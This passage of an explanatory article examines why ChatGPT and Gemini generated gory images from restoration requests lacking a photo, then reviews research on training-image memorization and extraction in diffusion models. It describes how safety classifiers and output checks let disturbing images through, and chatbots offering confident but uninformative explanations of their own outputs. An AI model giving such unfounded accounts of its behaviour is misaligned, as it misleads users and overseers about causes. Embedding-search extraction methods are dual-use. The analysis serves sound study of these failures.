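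The results for the blank white image suggest that the two systems handle attachments differently. ChatGPT may have checked only whether a file was present, in which case a white file would pass. Gemini may have treated the white image as something to edit, and repairing damage in a blank image would leave it blank. With no file to edit, it may have switched to making a new picture. These are guesses based on only one reporter's attempts. Replies to Kashtanova's post showed pictures that ChatGPT had made from the same request, so ChatGPT did not always notice the missing file. The reporter may have got a different result because chatbots choose their words partly at random, or because OpenAI had changed something in between.

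### Where the disturbing content could come from

Without a photograph, the system has to make up what the picture shows. The missing file alone does not explain the gore, because the system could have made up something ordinary, such as a family on a beach.

A little probability helps to keep the possible causes apart. Let $r$ be the request and $d$ a description of the scene that the system settles on, whether it writes the description out or not. The chance of a disturbing picture is then

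$$P(\text{disturbing} \mid r) = \sum_d P(d \mid r)\,P(\text{disturbing} \mid d, r)$$

The chance of a disturbing picture depends on how likely the system is to settle on a given scene and how often that scene produces a disturbing picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system settles on an ordinary family photograph 90% of the time and a grim scene of decay or injury 10% of the time. If 0.1% of the family photographs and 30% of the grim scenes come out disturbing, about 3% of all pictures will be disturbing. If something in the request raises the share of grim scenes to 50%, that figure rises to about 15%, even though the image model has not changed.

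The wording could have this effect because a request for restoration already implies an old or damaged photograph. If the sender also apologizes for what the photograph shows, the most likely photographs are ones that someone would apologize for. Ludditus's request, by contrast, named a cat and a mouse and asked for a childish style, which made a grim picture unlikely. This comparison fits the wording explanation but is weak evidence for it, since it involves different requests and a single picture of the cat. The scenes ChatGPT made from the blank white image might count against the explanation if a bare request to restore the image was enough to produce them, but Android Authority does not give the exact wording it used.

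The chat model may also write the grim scene into the prompt, as GPT-4 wrote mud into the pig farm prompts. A request to restore a missing photograph leaves much more for the chat model to fill in. It might describe a water-damaged portrait of a man with a fish's head, and the image model would then be following its instructions correctly by drawing it. In *ChatGPT image bias*, Popular AI (2026) advises users to inspect such rewritten prompts where they can.

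The BBC reported that ChatGPT gave some of Mindgard's pictures titles that matched their grim content, which is a small clue about where the scenes came from. If the system wrote the titles before generating the pictures, the chat model had already chosen the scenes. If it wrote them afterward by looking at the finished pictures, the titles are not evidence of where the scenes came from. OpenAI's logs would show which came first.

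ChatGPT can also draw on a user's other conversations. *June 2026 (Theme: Through Time)* (2026), a post in OpenAI's user forum, says that OpenAI improved ChatGPT's memory for paying users on May 5, so that it relies more on past chats, saved memories and, where available, files and Gmail. The author noticed the effect after typing a very simple image prompt. When a request names no subject, this material can have more influence on the picture, so someone who had spent the week discussing horror films might get darker pictures than someone who had been planning a wedding. Nobody has reported checking whether this affected the restored photographs.

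Perhaps nothing in the request or the chat pointed toward horror. With no subject to constrain it, the system may draw from a very broad range of pictures, including a few disturbing ones. As with the Loab thread, a small share of these among many attempts would be enough to start a trend on social media.

But Gemini produced a picture too extreme to publish on the third attempt. If 1% of its pictures were that extreme, the chance of getting at least one in three attempts would be $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%. At 10%, it would be 27%. Three attempts by one reporter are too few to settle the rate. A stronger objection is that most photographs people take and share are ordinary. A random draw from them should give mostly birthdays, pets and landscapes, but Android Authority found that ChatGPT's pictures were never really normal.

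The broad-range explanation can partly answer this objection. Weak guidance gives more varied but less coherent pictures, so a model with almost no subject to follow may merge parts that don't belong together, which could explain a fish's head on a man's body. It explains coherent pictures of violence much less well, so the wording or an invented description seems the more likely cause of those.

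Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, blamed the training data. He wrote that the artificial picture he saw "has ties to real images, and the real world". That is surely true in a broad sense, because a model that had never seen an injury would struggle to draw one convincingly. But the model's harmless pictures come from the same training data, so the data alone can't explain why this request led to violence. The model could also have made a realistic picture of a dead person without a photograph of that person, by combining ordinary portraits with film stills, stage makeup and news photographs. To show that a particular victim's photograph was the source, someone would have to find it in the training data and show that it closely matches the generated picture.

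### Why the system showed the picture

Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) summarizes two of the checks in OpenAI's safety documents. Text classifiers are supposed to block harmful requests before generation begins, and a reasoning model is supposed to evaluate the finished picture before the user sees it. A disturbing picture can therefore be generated without any user seeing it. When a user does see one, we need to explain both why it was generated and why the checks didn't stop it.

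A request to restore a photograph contains nothing obviously harmful, so a classifier that reads only the request is unlikely to block it. Catching disturbing pictures then depends mostly on the check on the finished picture. Suppose 3% of the pictures are disturbing and this check stops 95% of those. Users would still see 15 disturbing pictures for every 10,000 generated.

A picture can also reach the user because the rules allow it. Imperatrice reports that people particularly liked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for its looser rules. If, in the same example, the rules permit half of the disturbing pictures, the check lets all of those through along with 5% of the rest. Users would then see disturbing pictures in nearly 1.6% of cases, about ten times as often, even though the image model and the check's accuracy are unchanged. OpenAI's published rules might well permit a surreal man with a fish's head,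 but they prohibit photorealistic sexual violence, so in that case the check either missed the picture or did not run.

The same distinction applies to OpenAI's response to the BBC. Safeguards against a type of prompt can block the request or the picture without changing what the image model would draw. If users stopped seeing such pictures after June, they would be better off, but this would be weak evidence about what had caused the pictures.

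### The chatbots' own explanations

Both chatbots readily offered explanations when users complained. ChatGPT told Android Authority that the picture was "a hallucinated scene rather than a restoration". When the reporter objected that it should have mentioned the problem, ChatGPT agreed. Gemini told Ludditus that the complaint was right and that it had had a "phantom image" moment.

"Hallucinated" is the usual word for things that AI systems make up. The reporter already knew the scene was made up, because the white image contained nothing, but didn't know why the system had made up that particular scene. The reply doesn't explain this.

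Even a more detailed reply might not be evidence about the cause. A chatbot produces its explanation as it does any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given the conversation so far. That conversation includes a strange picture and an annoyed user, so an apology is likely whatever went wrong. If a separate image model drew the picture, the chat model has no access to the activations inside it. The chat model may have access to the description it sent and could then repeat it accurately, but a log would be more reliable.

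Bayes' rule expresses the problem exactly. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the chat model wrote a gory description, $B$ the hypothesis that the image model added gore to a harmless one, and $s$ the chatbot's statement that it hallucinated the scene. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid s)}{P(B \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid A)}{P(s \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If the chatbot would make the statement in 90% of conversations under either hypothesis, the first fraction on the right is 1, and hearing the statement should not change anyone's beliefs. Popular AI likewise concludes that a chatbot's explanation does not by itself reveal the cause.

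A user can test how informative such apologies are by giving the chatbot a real damaged photograph, letting it restore the photograph correctly, and then complaining that it invented the whole scene. If it apologizes for a hallucination that never happened, its apologies for real ones carry little information.

### What kind of model drew the pictures

Most tools for looking inside image generators were built for diffusion models, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT or Gemini used one here. OpenAI's 2025 safety document for the image generator in GPT-4o, a predecessor of Images 2.0, described it as autoregressive, unlike DALL-E, a diffusion model. Google's 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models says they can output images as discrete tokens, as many autoregressive image models do. Developers can change the design between versions, so these documents don't show how Images 2.0 or Nano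 Banana 2 works. Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026) reports that Images 2.0 has a standard mode as well as the thinking mode, but each mode could use either design.

An autoregressive model produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. It represents the picture as a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and predicts each token from the prompt $c$ and the tokens before it:

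$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c)$$

At each position the sampler picks one token at random according to these probabilities. A decoder then turns the finished sequence into pixels.

Some methods from diffusion research carry over to this design easily. An investigator can fix all the random choices with a seed, change one word of the prompt and run the model again, although a change in an early token can alter everything that follows. The sampler can also apply a form of guidance by comparing the scores for the next token with and without the prompt. Replacing a component's output in one run with its output from another works in any neural network. But tools that follow a concept from one denoising step to the next don't work here, because this design has no denoising steps.

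An investigator could also use the token sequence to find out when a picture turned gory. They could keep the first 100 tokens of the picture and have the model generate the rest 200 times, then do the same with the first 200 tokens, and so on. If 5% of the completions are gory after 100 tokens and 80% after 200, the tokens between those points made gore likely. A similar test works on a diffusion model if the investigator saves a half-finished latent and adds fresh noise at the remaining steps.

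Some image generators combine the two designs. A transformer produces a compact plan of the picture, and a diffusion model turns the plan into pixels. Tools for diffusion models would apply to the second part. They might explain the texture of the fish's scales, but the transformer would probably determine that the picture contains a fish's head. For now, these differences matter mainly to OpenAI and Google, because outsiders cannot inspect the parameters of either company's model.

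### A test that an insider could run

OpenAI could distinguish most of these explanations using its archived versions of the chat model and image model that ChatGPT used in May and early June. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT's Images 2.5* (2026) reports that ChatGPT moved from Images 2.0 to 2.5 on September 8, so anyone who tries the request in ChatGPT now is probably testing a different image model.

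The experiment would test three wordings of the request on fresh accounts with memory switched off. The first would be a plain request for a restoration, the second would add an instruction not to ask questions, and the third would add an apology for the photograph's content. Each would run with no attachment, with a blank white image, and with a real damaged photograph. A tenth condition would be a request for "a photograph" with nothing attached.

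Each condition needs many seeds because disturbing pictures may be rare. With 500 pictures per condition, the experiment could easily miss a difference between rates of 2% and 4%, because that gap is less than twice its standard error. With 2,000 pictures, the gap is nearly four times its standard error. Ten conditions would then require 20,000 pictures, a small number for a company of OpenAI's size.

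For every run, OpenAI would record whether the chatbot drew a picture or asked for the file, the rewritten prompt the image model received, the picture before any filtering, the scores the filters gave it, and whether the user would have seen it. People who did not know which condition a picture came from would rate how disturbing it was. They would have to rate the blocked pictures too, because otherwise a good filter could make the image model look harmless.

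If the apology raises the rate of disturbing pictures and the other wordings don't, the hint in the wording is a cause. If the bare request for "a photograph" produces just as many, that strongly supports the broad-range explanation, and the idea of a lost photograph has little to do with the problem. If pictures with high filter scores still reached the user, OpenAI should look at where it set the threshold. Low scores for pictures the raters found horrifying would mean the filter is poor at recognizing them.

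The rewritten prompts allow a more direct intervention. If many of them already describe injuries, OpenAI could send those descriptions straight to the image model with new seeds, and send neutral descriptions with the seeds that had produced the gory pictures. If the gore follows the descriptions, the chat model introduced it. If the neutral descriptions still produce gore, the cause is in the image model, and researchers would have to examine its components. In a system without a separate written description, they would have to start with the components, perhaps by swapping activations between a run that turned violent and one that did not. To test the effect of memory, OpenAI could repeat part of the experiment with invented chat histories, some about horror films and some about gardening.

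Nightingale's suspicion about the training data would remain untested, because all of these runs use a model that has already finished training.

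## Memorized training images and where the model keeps them

Nightingale suspected that ChatGPT's violent pictures were based on real photographs. Such a suspicion is easiest to confirm when the model reproduces a training image, or a large part of one, almost exactly, because someone can compare the two side by side. Researchers call this kind of reproduction memorization.

In January 2023, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that well-known image generators can reproduce images from their training data. When they entered the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, Stable Diffusion 1.4 returned her Wikipedia profile picture almost unchanged.

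Stable Diffusion's training set had 160 million images, too many to compare with every output. Nasr and colleagues therefore started with the 350,000 images that had the most near-duplicates in the training set. They used each image's caption as a prompt and generated 500 pictures from it, 175 million in total. Pictures made from different seeds normally differ, so if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a copy. Only then did they check it against the training images, using the distance

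$$\ell(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the $d$ pixel values of the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy. The Lotz portrait had a distance of 0.031. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

This threshold identified 94 copies, and inspecting the 1,000 most suspicious pictures by eye added 13. The total of 107 is about one for every 3,300 captions, even though these captions were the most likely to produce copies. Most of the copied images occurred at least 100 times in the training set, and 58% were photographs of a recognizable person.

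An image doesn't have to be duplicated in the training data for a model to memorize it. Nasr and colleagues got Google's Imagen to reproduce 3 of 500 highly unusual images that occurred only once, along with 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images they tried. They got no copies from Stable Diffusion, a smaller model, when they tried 10,000 unusual images. They attribute the difference to Imagen's greater size, longer training and smaller dataset, but comparing two finished models can't show how much each of these contributed.

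### Exact copies, template copies and a similarity score

Pixel distance is generally a poor way to recognize copies. When Nasr and colleagues used a strict threshold on small pictures, nearly all the supposed copies were blue skies and green landscapes, which are close to any other blue sky or green landscape. A real copy shifted slightly to the left can have a large pixel distance from the original.

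Most later studies use SSCD, a neural network trained to recognize copies of a picture even after someone has edited them. It turns each picture into a vector $v$, and the similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{v_a \cdot v_b}{\lVert v_a\rVert\,\lVert v_b\rVert}$$

Identical pictures have a similarity score of 1. Researchers commonly count a score above 0.7 as a copy, though some use 0.5. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) measured an average score of 0.90 between training images and the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from prompts known to produce exact copies. For ordinary training captions, the average was 0.17.

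*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) distinguishes exact copies from template copies, which reproduce only part of the training image. For example, the same sofa may appear in the same position every time while the wall behind it changes color. Online shops are a likely source, since they often show one photograph in many variants. Kowalczuk and colleagues note that SSCD measures template copies poorly because the parts that vary lower the score. The figures below are for exact copies unless stated otherwise.

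### The padding in Stable Diffusion 1.4

Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, traced much of the exact copying in version 1.4 to parts of the text encoder's input that users don't type. The encoder comes from CLIP and always produces 77 embeddings. The first is for a start marker, and the next ones are for the prompt's tokens and an end marker. Most prompts are far shorter than 77 tokens, so the software fills the remaining positions with padding, which in version 1.4 is the end marker repeated.

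CLIP's training compared pictures with captions only through the embedding at the end marker. The encoder works from left to right, so this embedding can draw on every word before it and becomes a summary of the whole prompt. The padding repeats the same token after the same words, so its embeddings are nearly identical to that summary.

If a name takes up five tokens, the end marker and the padding fill 71 of the 77 positions. If the denoiser paid equal attention to every position after the start marker, 71/76 of it, or 93%, would go to near-copies of one summary. For a prompt of 60 tokens, the share would be 16/76, or 21%. Real attention isn't equal, but the calculation shows why short prompts might be more vulnerable. According to Kim and No, every memorized prompt reported before their study had fewer than 40 tokens.

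To test this idea, Kim and No needed prompts that reliably produce copies. Webster had published 500 candidates, but some work only with certain seeds and others give badly degraded pictures. Kim and No kept 86 that consistently gave an exact copy and added 372 from a later collection, for a total of 458. They then changed the embeddings before passing them to the denoiser and compared each new picture with the one the model made from the unaltered embeddings.

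| Change to the embeddings | Similarity to the unaltered picture |
|---|---|
| Keep only the prompt words (and the start marker) | 0.04 |
| Set the prompt words to zero | 0.42 |
| Set the end marker to zero | 0.95 |
| Set the padding to zero | 0.07 |
| Replace the padding with the end marker's embedding | 0.85 |
| Replace the prompt words and the end marker with the average padding embedding | 0.50 |

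Although CLIP was trained to produce the end marker's embedding as its summary, removing that embedding changes almost nothing in the image because dozens of near-copies remain in the padding. Removing a real cause can therefore have little effect when copies of it remain. Removing the padding changes the image completely.

The prompt words still matter somewhat. When their embeddings are set to zero, the pictures keep their general structure, but the score falls to 0.42, below even the lenient threshold for a copy. The figures of 0.04 and 0.07 also call for caution, because zeroing embeddings can degrade the whole picture, as it did when only the prompt words remained.

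Kim and No got stronger evidence from a gentler change. They filled the empty positions with exclamation marks instead of end markers, and the similarity fell to 0.14. It fell to 0.08 when they also set the single remaining end marker to zero. In both cases the pictures still matched their prompts about as well as before. The change had almost no effect on quality for 1,500 prompts that don't produce copies, so it seems to affect copying in particular.

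The result also explains why deleting a "trigger" word stops the model from copying a training image, as earlier studies found, while setting a prompt word's embedding to zero does much less. Deleting a word before encoding changes the summary, and with it every padding position. Someone who tests a prompt by deleting words can therefore find a word that matters but be wrong about how its influence reaches the denoiser.

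Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes far fewer exact copies than version 1.4. It uses a different version of CLIP, whose padding no longer repeats the end marker. Kim and No argue that the padding is the main reason for the drop, rather than the removal of duplicates from the training data. But the encoder, padding and data all changed at once, so comparing the two versions can't separate their effects. Retraining version 1.4 on its original data with only the padding changed would isolate the padding's effect.

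The padding does not explain all copying either. Kowalczuk and colleagues still found exact copies in Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has the newer encoder. In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) measured how much attention the denoiser gives each position. For exact copies in version 1.4, the end marker received more attention than usual, but several other tokens often received more than it did. For template copies in version 2.0, the end marker received no more attention than usual, and less than usual in the early steps.

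In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found template copies in DeepFloyd IF, which has an entirely different text encoder. Their remedy spreads attention more evenly across the tokens in the early steps, doubles the weight of the prompt words and cuts the weight of the padding to a tenth. The doubling made the pictures follow the prompt better without making them noticeably more like the training images. This supports Kim and No's view that the words' own embeddings are not the main cause of copying.

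### How a copy forms during denoising

The padding explains how the prompt triggers a copy of the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. The denoiser has to produce that copy from its own parameters, because the encoder contains no photograph of her to pass on.

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) gives a mathematical account of this in terms of estimates of the finished latent. The noise predictions with and without the prompt each imply one such estimate, and guidance combines the two estimates in the same way as it combines the predictions.

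At the first step, the estimate without the prompt is close to $\mu$, the average of all training latents. With an ordinary prompt the estimate is an average too, but with a memorized prompt it can already be close to one particular training latent $z^*$, whatever the seed. For a guidance weight $w$, the guided estimate $\hat z$ is then roughly

$$\hat z \approx \mu + w\,(z^* - \mu)$$

Suppose one number in the latent is 0.1 on average and 0.3 in the memorized image, and the guidance weight is 7.5. The guided estimate is 0.1 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.6, far beyond the memorized value of 0.3. Guidance exaggerates every difference between the memorized image and the average, so the sampler takes a large step in that direction.

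The next prediction without the prompt starts from the latent that this step produced. That latent already contains traces of the image, so this prediction starts to move toward the image too. If both predictions reach $z^*$ by the last step, their difference is zero, so the guidance weight no longer matters, and the result is a copy. This also explains why leaving guidance off during the first few steps can prevent copying.

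The proofs assume a denoiser that makes the best possible predictions, which no trained network does, so Kim and colleagues tested the results on 446 pairs of prompts and training images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 20 seeds each. For 135 prompts, at least one seed produced a copy. With these prompts, the estimates were closer to the training image from the first step and stayed closer throughout. The difference between the predictions with and without the prompt peaked early and then shrank. A small difference alone doesn't show copying, because the two predictions can also agree on something else.

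The last denoising steps can show which part of a picture is copied. *TACO* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) slightly disturbs the latent and measures how sharply the difference between the two predictions responds at each position, which it calls curvature. For memorized pictures, curvature rises steeply near the end, at the same positions from one step to the next. TACO combines the curvature from the last two of 50 steps into a map of the copied region.

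On template copies from version 1.4, the map's overlap with the true region was 0.942, where 1 is a perfect match. Marking the whole picture as copied scores 0.563 on the same test because the copied regions are large. For version 2.1, the figures were 0.957 and 0.648. A map like this could show that the sofa is copied and the wall is new, which a single similarity score can't. But it doesn't show which parameters of the denoiser produced the copy.

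### Cutting out the memorization weights

Two methods from 2024, NeMo and Wanda, search for those parameters. NeMo looks for neurons in the denoiser's cross-attention layers that are unusually active for a memorized prompt, tests whether each one affects the copying, and switches off those that do. Wanda, originally developed for language models, targets a different kind of layer. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations passing through it, then removes the 1% of weights with the highest scores for the memorized prompt.

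Both methods seemed to work. If they had found where the images were stored, a developer could delete a stranger's portrait from a finished model without harming anything else.

Kowalczuk and colleagues, who include all five creators of NeMo, tested whether pruning had removed the images. They kept the pruned model fixed and searched for a text embedding that would bring each image back. The search could give the denoiser embeddings that no written prompt would produce. They counted an image as still memorized if at least one of ten seeds gave a picture with a similarity to it above 0.7.

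| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With the original prompt | With an altered embedding |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0.98 | |
| After NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| After Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 |

After NeMo, the altered embeddings recovered practically every image. After Wanda, they recovered 72%, although none of the images had appeared with its original prompt. Removing 10% of the weights instead of 1% eliminated the images but substantially damaged everything else the model generated. On version 2.0, the altered embeddings recovered all of the images after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

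This test could "recover" images that the model never stored. A text embedding for version 1.4 has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, while the latent of an image has only 16,384. A long enough search could therefore encode an image in the embedding itself, and the denoiser would only have to reproduce it.

Kowalczuk and colleagues checked for this by running the same search on images the model had not memorized. None passed the threshold, but their average similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.48, so the search puts some information about the picture into the embedding. The control makes the result convincing, but the test only works if the search is short, because a search more than ten times as long could reliably reproduce an arbitrary image.

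### Is a memorized image stored in one place?

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorization isn't local at all. They support this with findings about embeddings, activations and weights.

They took a single memorized image and started the search from 100 random points. All 100 searches found an embedding that reproduced the image, and these embeddings were even more spread out than the starting points. The original caption and inputs close to it are therefore not the only ones that produce the image. But different embeddings can lead to the same stored image, so this result reveals little about how the model stores it.

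The 100 embeddings also caused very different activations at the first denoising step, about as different as those for prompts that reproduce 100 different images. This is not very surprising in the layers where NeMo works, because those layers compute their values directly from the text embedding. Kowalczuk and colleagues found similar variation in the rest of the denoiser, which is more informative. Still, the activations could become more similar at later steps.

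Finally, NeMo and Wanda selected different weights for the same picture depending on which embedding they started from. In most layers, Wanda's selections for two embeddings overlapped by less than 60%. NeMo's selections seemed more consistent mainly because it selected nothing in three of the seven layers, and the researchers counted two empty selections as perfect agreement. The two methods also differed in which layers they identified as important.

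These results are strong evidence that neither method finds the place where an image is stored. They are weaker evidence that no such place exists, because a better method might find a set of weights that every way of retrieving the image depends on. The fix that worked suggests that the information is spread widely. Kowalczuk and colleagues adjusted all of the model's parameters, training it to draw a similar but different image whenever an altered embedding would have produced a memorized one. Afterward, altered embeddings recovered only 2% of the images, and general image quality did not decline. A less compute-intensive method that trains a small set of added parameters failed, as did methods for removing whole concepts.

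The pruning results show that even if removing a part of the model stops an output, the content wasn't necessarily stored in that part. The part may only have connected one prompt to the content. In the hypothetical case of the lemon picture with a portrait in the window, a developer might prune a few neurons and find that "old photograph" no longer produces the woman's face. Her portrait could still be in the file that people download, and someone could extract it. Breaking the connection may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and accepts only typed prompts, but it isn't enough for an open-weight model.

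To show that the removed weights stored the content, a researcher would have to show that other inputs can't retrieve it either. It would also help to copy those weights into a version of the model that never saw the portrait and check whether the face appears. If it did, that would be hard to explain unless the weights held much of the portrait. A failed transfer would be weaker evidence, because weights that work in one network may do nothing useful in another.

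*From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026) describes another test, which uses a training image and no prompt. The researchers give the image to the denoiser and repeatedly feed its output back in, with the denoiser's assumed noise level held fixed. An ordinary image soon changes into a different one, but a memorized image stays the same. The higher the noise level at which it stays the same, the more firmly the model has memorized it.

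For an ideal denoiser and an image with a single neighbor at distance $d$, the highest such noise level is approximately

$$\sigma_c \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{2\log(1/\theta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the image's small share of the training data. Doubling the distance doubles $\sigma_c$. Going from one copy in 10,000 to two raises it by only about 4%. An unusual image can therefore be firmly memorized after appearing once, even though its small share of the data makes the model very unlikely to draw it.

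López Amado and colleagues tested this by planting images in the training data of two small models. Each planted image went into only one model, so they could separate the effect of training on an image from the effect of the image itself. They then generated 100,000 pictures from each model. Images planted fewer than about eight times never appeared. Among all the planted images that never appeared, the test still identified 88% of the colored handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the rest of the training data, and 22% of the photographs, which came from a dataset similar to it. The test was set to a 5% false alarm rate, so 22% is well above chance, but it still missed most of those photographs.

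So a model can keep an image that it never produces in ordinary use. Running this test on a model pruned with NeMo or Wanda would show whether the images are still there. Because the test doesn't involve searching for an embedding, it would avoid the objection that the embedding supplied the image.

### Why so much depends on one model from 2022

Almost all of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4. To study copying, researchers need a model they can open, training data they can search, and a list of prompts known to produce copies, and version 1.4 has all three. Kowalczuk and colleagues call it the only model with a comprehensive public list. Making such a list for another model takes a lot of computation (the 2023 search generated 175 million images), and newer models trained on cleaner data probably produce fewer copies for the same effort. Researchers also want results they can compare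 with earlier ones, so they have more reason to use version 1.4 as studies of it accumulate.

In November 2026, *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* still tested its method on version 1.4 with 500 known prompts. *Broken Memories* (2026) used 500 prompts for versions 1.4 and 1.5 and only 219 for version 2.1.

Some researchers instead plant memorized images by training a model further on images they choose. They then know exactly which images the model should have memorized. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) reports that verified examples are scarce for SDXL, a larger model from the same family, so its experiments gave SDXL extra training on 51 images and captions from Webster's list. *Broken Memories* also used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that others had trained further on 200 images, each repeated 200 times, together with 120,000 different ones.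 Each planted image made up one in 800 of the extra training examples for that model, whereas an image that occurred 100 times in Stable Diffusion's original training set made up less than one in a million. A method that removes planted images might therefore fail on images that the model memorized during its original training.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply to newer designs. The padding result depends on one text encoder, and NeMo was built for the cross-attention layers of a U-Net, which diffusion transformers don't have in the same form. Kim and No note that nobody has systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization.

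*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) found traces of memorization in Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer. The model no longer fully reproduced a template known from version 1.4, but a person still appeared in a recognizable pose, and the researchers could match the distorted picture to its source. A pose is much weaker evidence of memorization than a near-identical portrait. Clothing shops photograph thousands of people in the same few poses, so a model could learn a pose from all of them without memorizing any single photograph. Comparing the generated pictures with shop photographs outside the training data would show how often such a resemblance arises by chance.

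## Pictures that match nothing in the training data

Most generated pictures match no training image, whether they show an ordinary street or a man with the head of a fish. Copies are rare even when the prompt is the caption of a heavily duplicated training image. This is puzzling because a diffusion model that did its training task perfectly would produce only copies.

### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

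Take a training set of two "pictures", each of them a single number, −1 and +1. Training adds noise as before, $z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$, and the denoiser has to recover the clean value $z_0$. Only two clean values exist, so the best estimate is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy value. If both are equally common, this works out to

$$\hat z_0 = \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha_t z_t}{\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

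where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

If the noisy value is 0.2 early in generation, when $\alpha_t = 0.6$ and $\sigma_t = 0.8$, the weights are 59% for +1 and 41% for −1, and the estimate is about 0.19. Near the end, when $\alpha_t = 0.995$ and $\sigma_t = 0.1$, the same value gives an estimate of almost exactly 1, because so little noise is very unlikely to have turned −1 into 0.2. The sampler moves the number toward +1, which makes +1 even more probable at the next step. Every run therefore ends at one of the two training values.

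With a thousand photographs, the estimate likewise starts as a blend of all of them, then converges on one. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that any originality in a diffusion model must come from its failure to reach its training goal. We then need to explain why the failures look like plausible pictures and not like garbage.

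A real network doesn't reach the perfect solution for several reasons. Its design limits which functions it can compute, and it learns very steep functions poorly. According to *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), the training process also hinders memorization.

### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli studied denoisers built only from convolutions, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture. This design has two consequences. The prediction for a pixel depends only on a square neighborhood around it (locality), and the same neighborhood gets the same prediction wherever it lies in the picture (translation equivariance). They then derived the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. Its estimate for the pixel at position $x$ is

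$$\hat z_0(x) = \sum_p W_p\, p_{\text{center}}, \qquad W_p \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert N_x - \alpha_t p\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

Here $N_x$ is the noisy neighborhood of the pixel, $p$ runs over all patches of that size from anywhere in any training image, and the weights add up to 1. This is the weighted average from the two-number example, with small patches in place of whole pictures. (*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, by Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), uses the same weights to attribute pictures to training images.) Each pixel has its own weights, so one corner of the picture can end up matching a patch from one photograph and the opposite corner a patch from another.

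Their simplest example has one all-black and one all-white training image and neighborhoods of 3 × 3 pixels. An unrestricted perfect denoiser can return only those two images, but the restricted one can return any picture in which every pixel has the majority color of its neighborhood. A white stripe two pixels wide across the whole picture qualifies, because six of the nine pixels in each neighborhood centered on a stripe pixel are white. A single white pixel on black does not qualify, because the other eight pixels in its neighborhood are black. The number of pictures that qualify grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

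To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli ran it and trained networks from the same starting noise. The formula relied only on the training images and one measurement from the trained networks, the size of the neighborhood at each step, which shrinks as generation proceeds. On handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and faces, the median $r^2$ between the formula's pictures and the networks' was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also combined local denoisers to produce pictures that resembled those of real networks.

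Few explanations of neural networks predict individual outputs this well. But $r^2$ depends mostly on the large light and dark areas, so a prediction can score high and still get details wrong.

The assumption that position doesn't matter turned out to be too strong. Most networks surround the picture with zeros, and a neighborhood that contains zeros must lie near an edge, so the formula has to include this information about position. When Kamb and Ganguli trained networks without the zeros, the handwritten digits looked more like textures. For faces, a version of the formula that takes patches only from the same position described the U-Net better, possibly because eyes and mouths are in similar places throughout that dataset.

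The formula also accounts for extra limbs. The networks trained on clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same mistakes from the same noise. In the late steps, the neighborhoods are less than about 5 pixels wide, so whether a region becomes a sleeve depends on its immediate surroundings and not on how many sleeves the top already has. A top can therefore end up with three sleeves that each look right.

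Kamb and Ganguli derive locality from the model's convolutions, but Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, present evidence that it comes from the statistics of the training images. If so, a diffusion transformer could also learn to work locally, although nothing in its design forces it to.

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither the training data nor locality is enough to explain what a model produces. They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version, which shrinks the grid in three steps, produced new and fairly realistic faces. A version with four steps, in which each pixel's prediction depends on a larger area, mostly produced copies of the training photographs. A version with two steps produced badly distorted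 faces. Since the photographs were the same, the data alone can't explain these differences. Locality alone can't explain all the results either, because giving the standard network fewer channels blurred the faces without changing the area each prediction depends on.

A thousand images is a very small training set, and small changes to a network may matter less with millions. But the experiment makes it hard to claim that diffusion models in general produce sensible new pictures, since some network designs happen to suit photographs of faces and similar ones don't.

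### Where the patch theory stops

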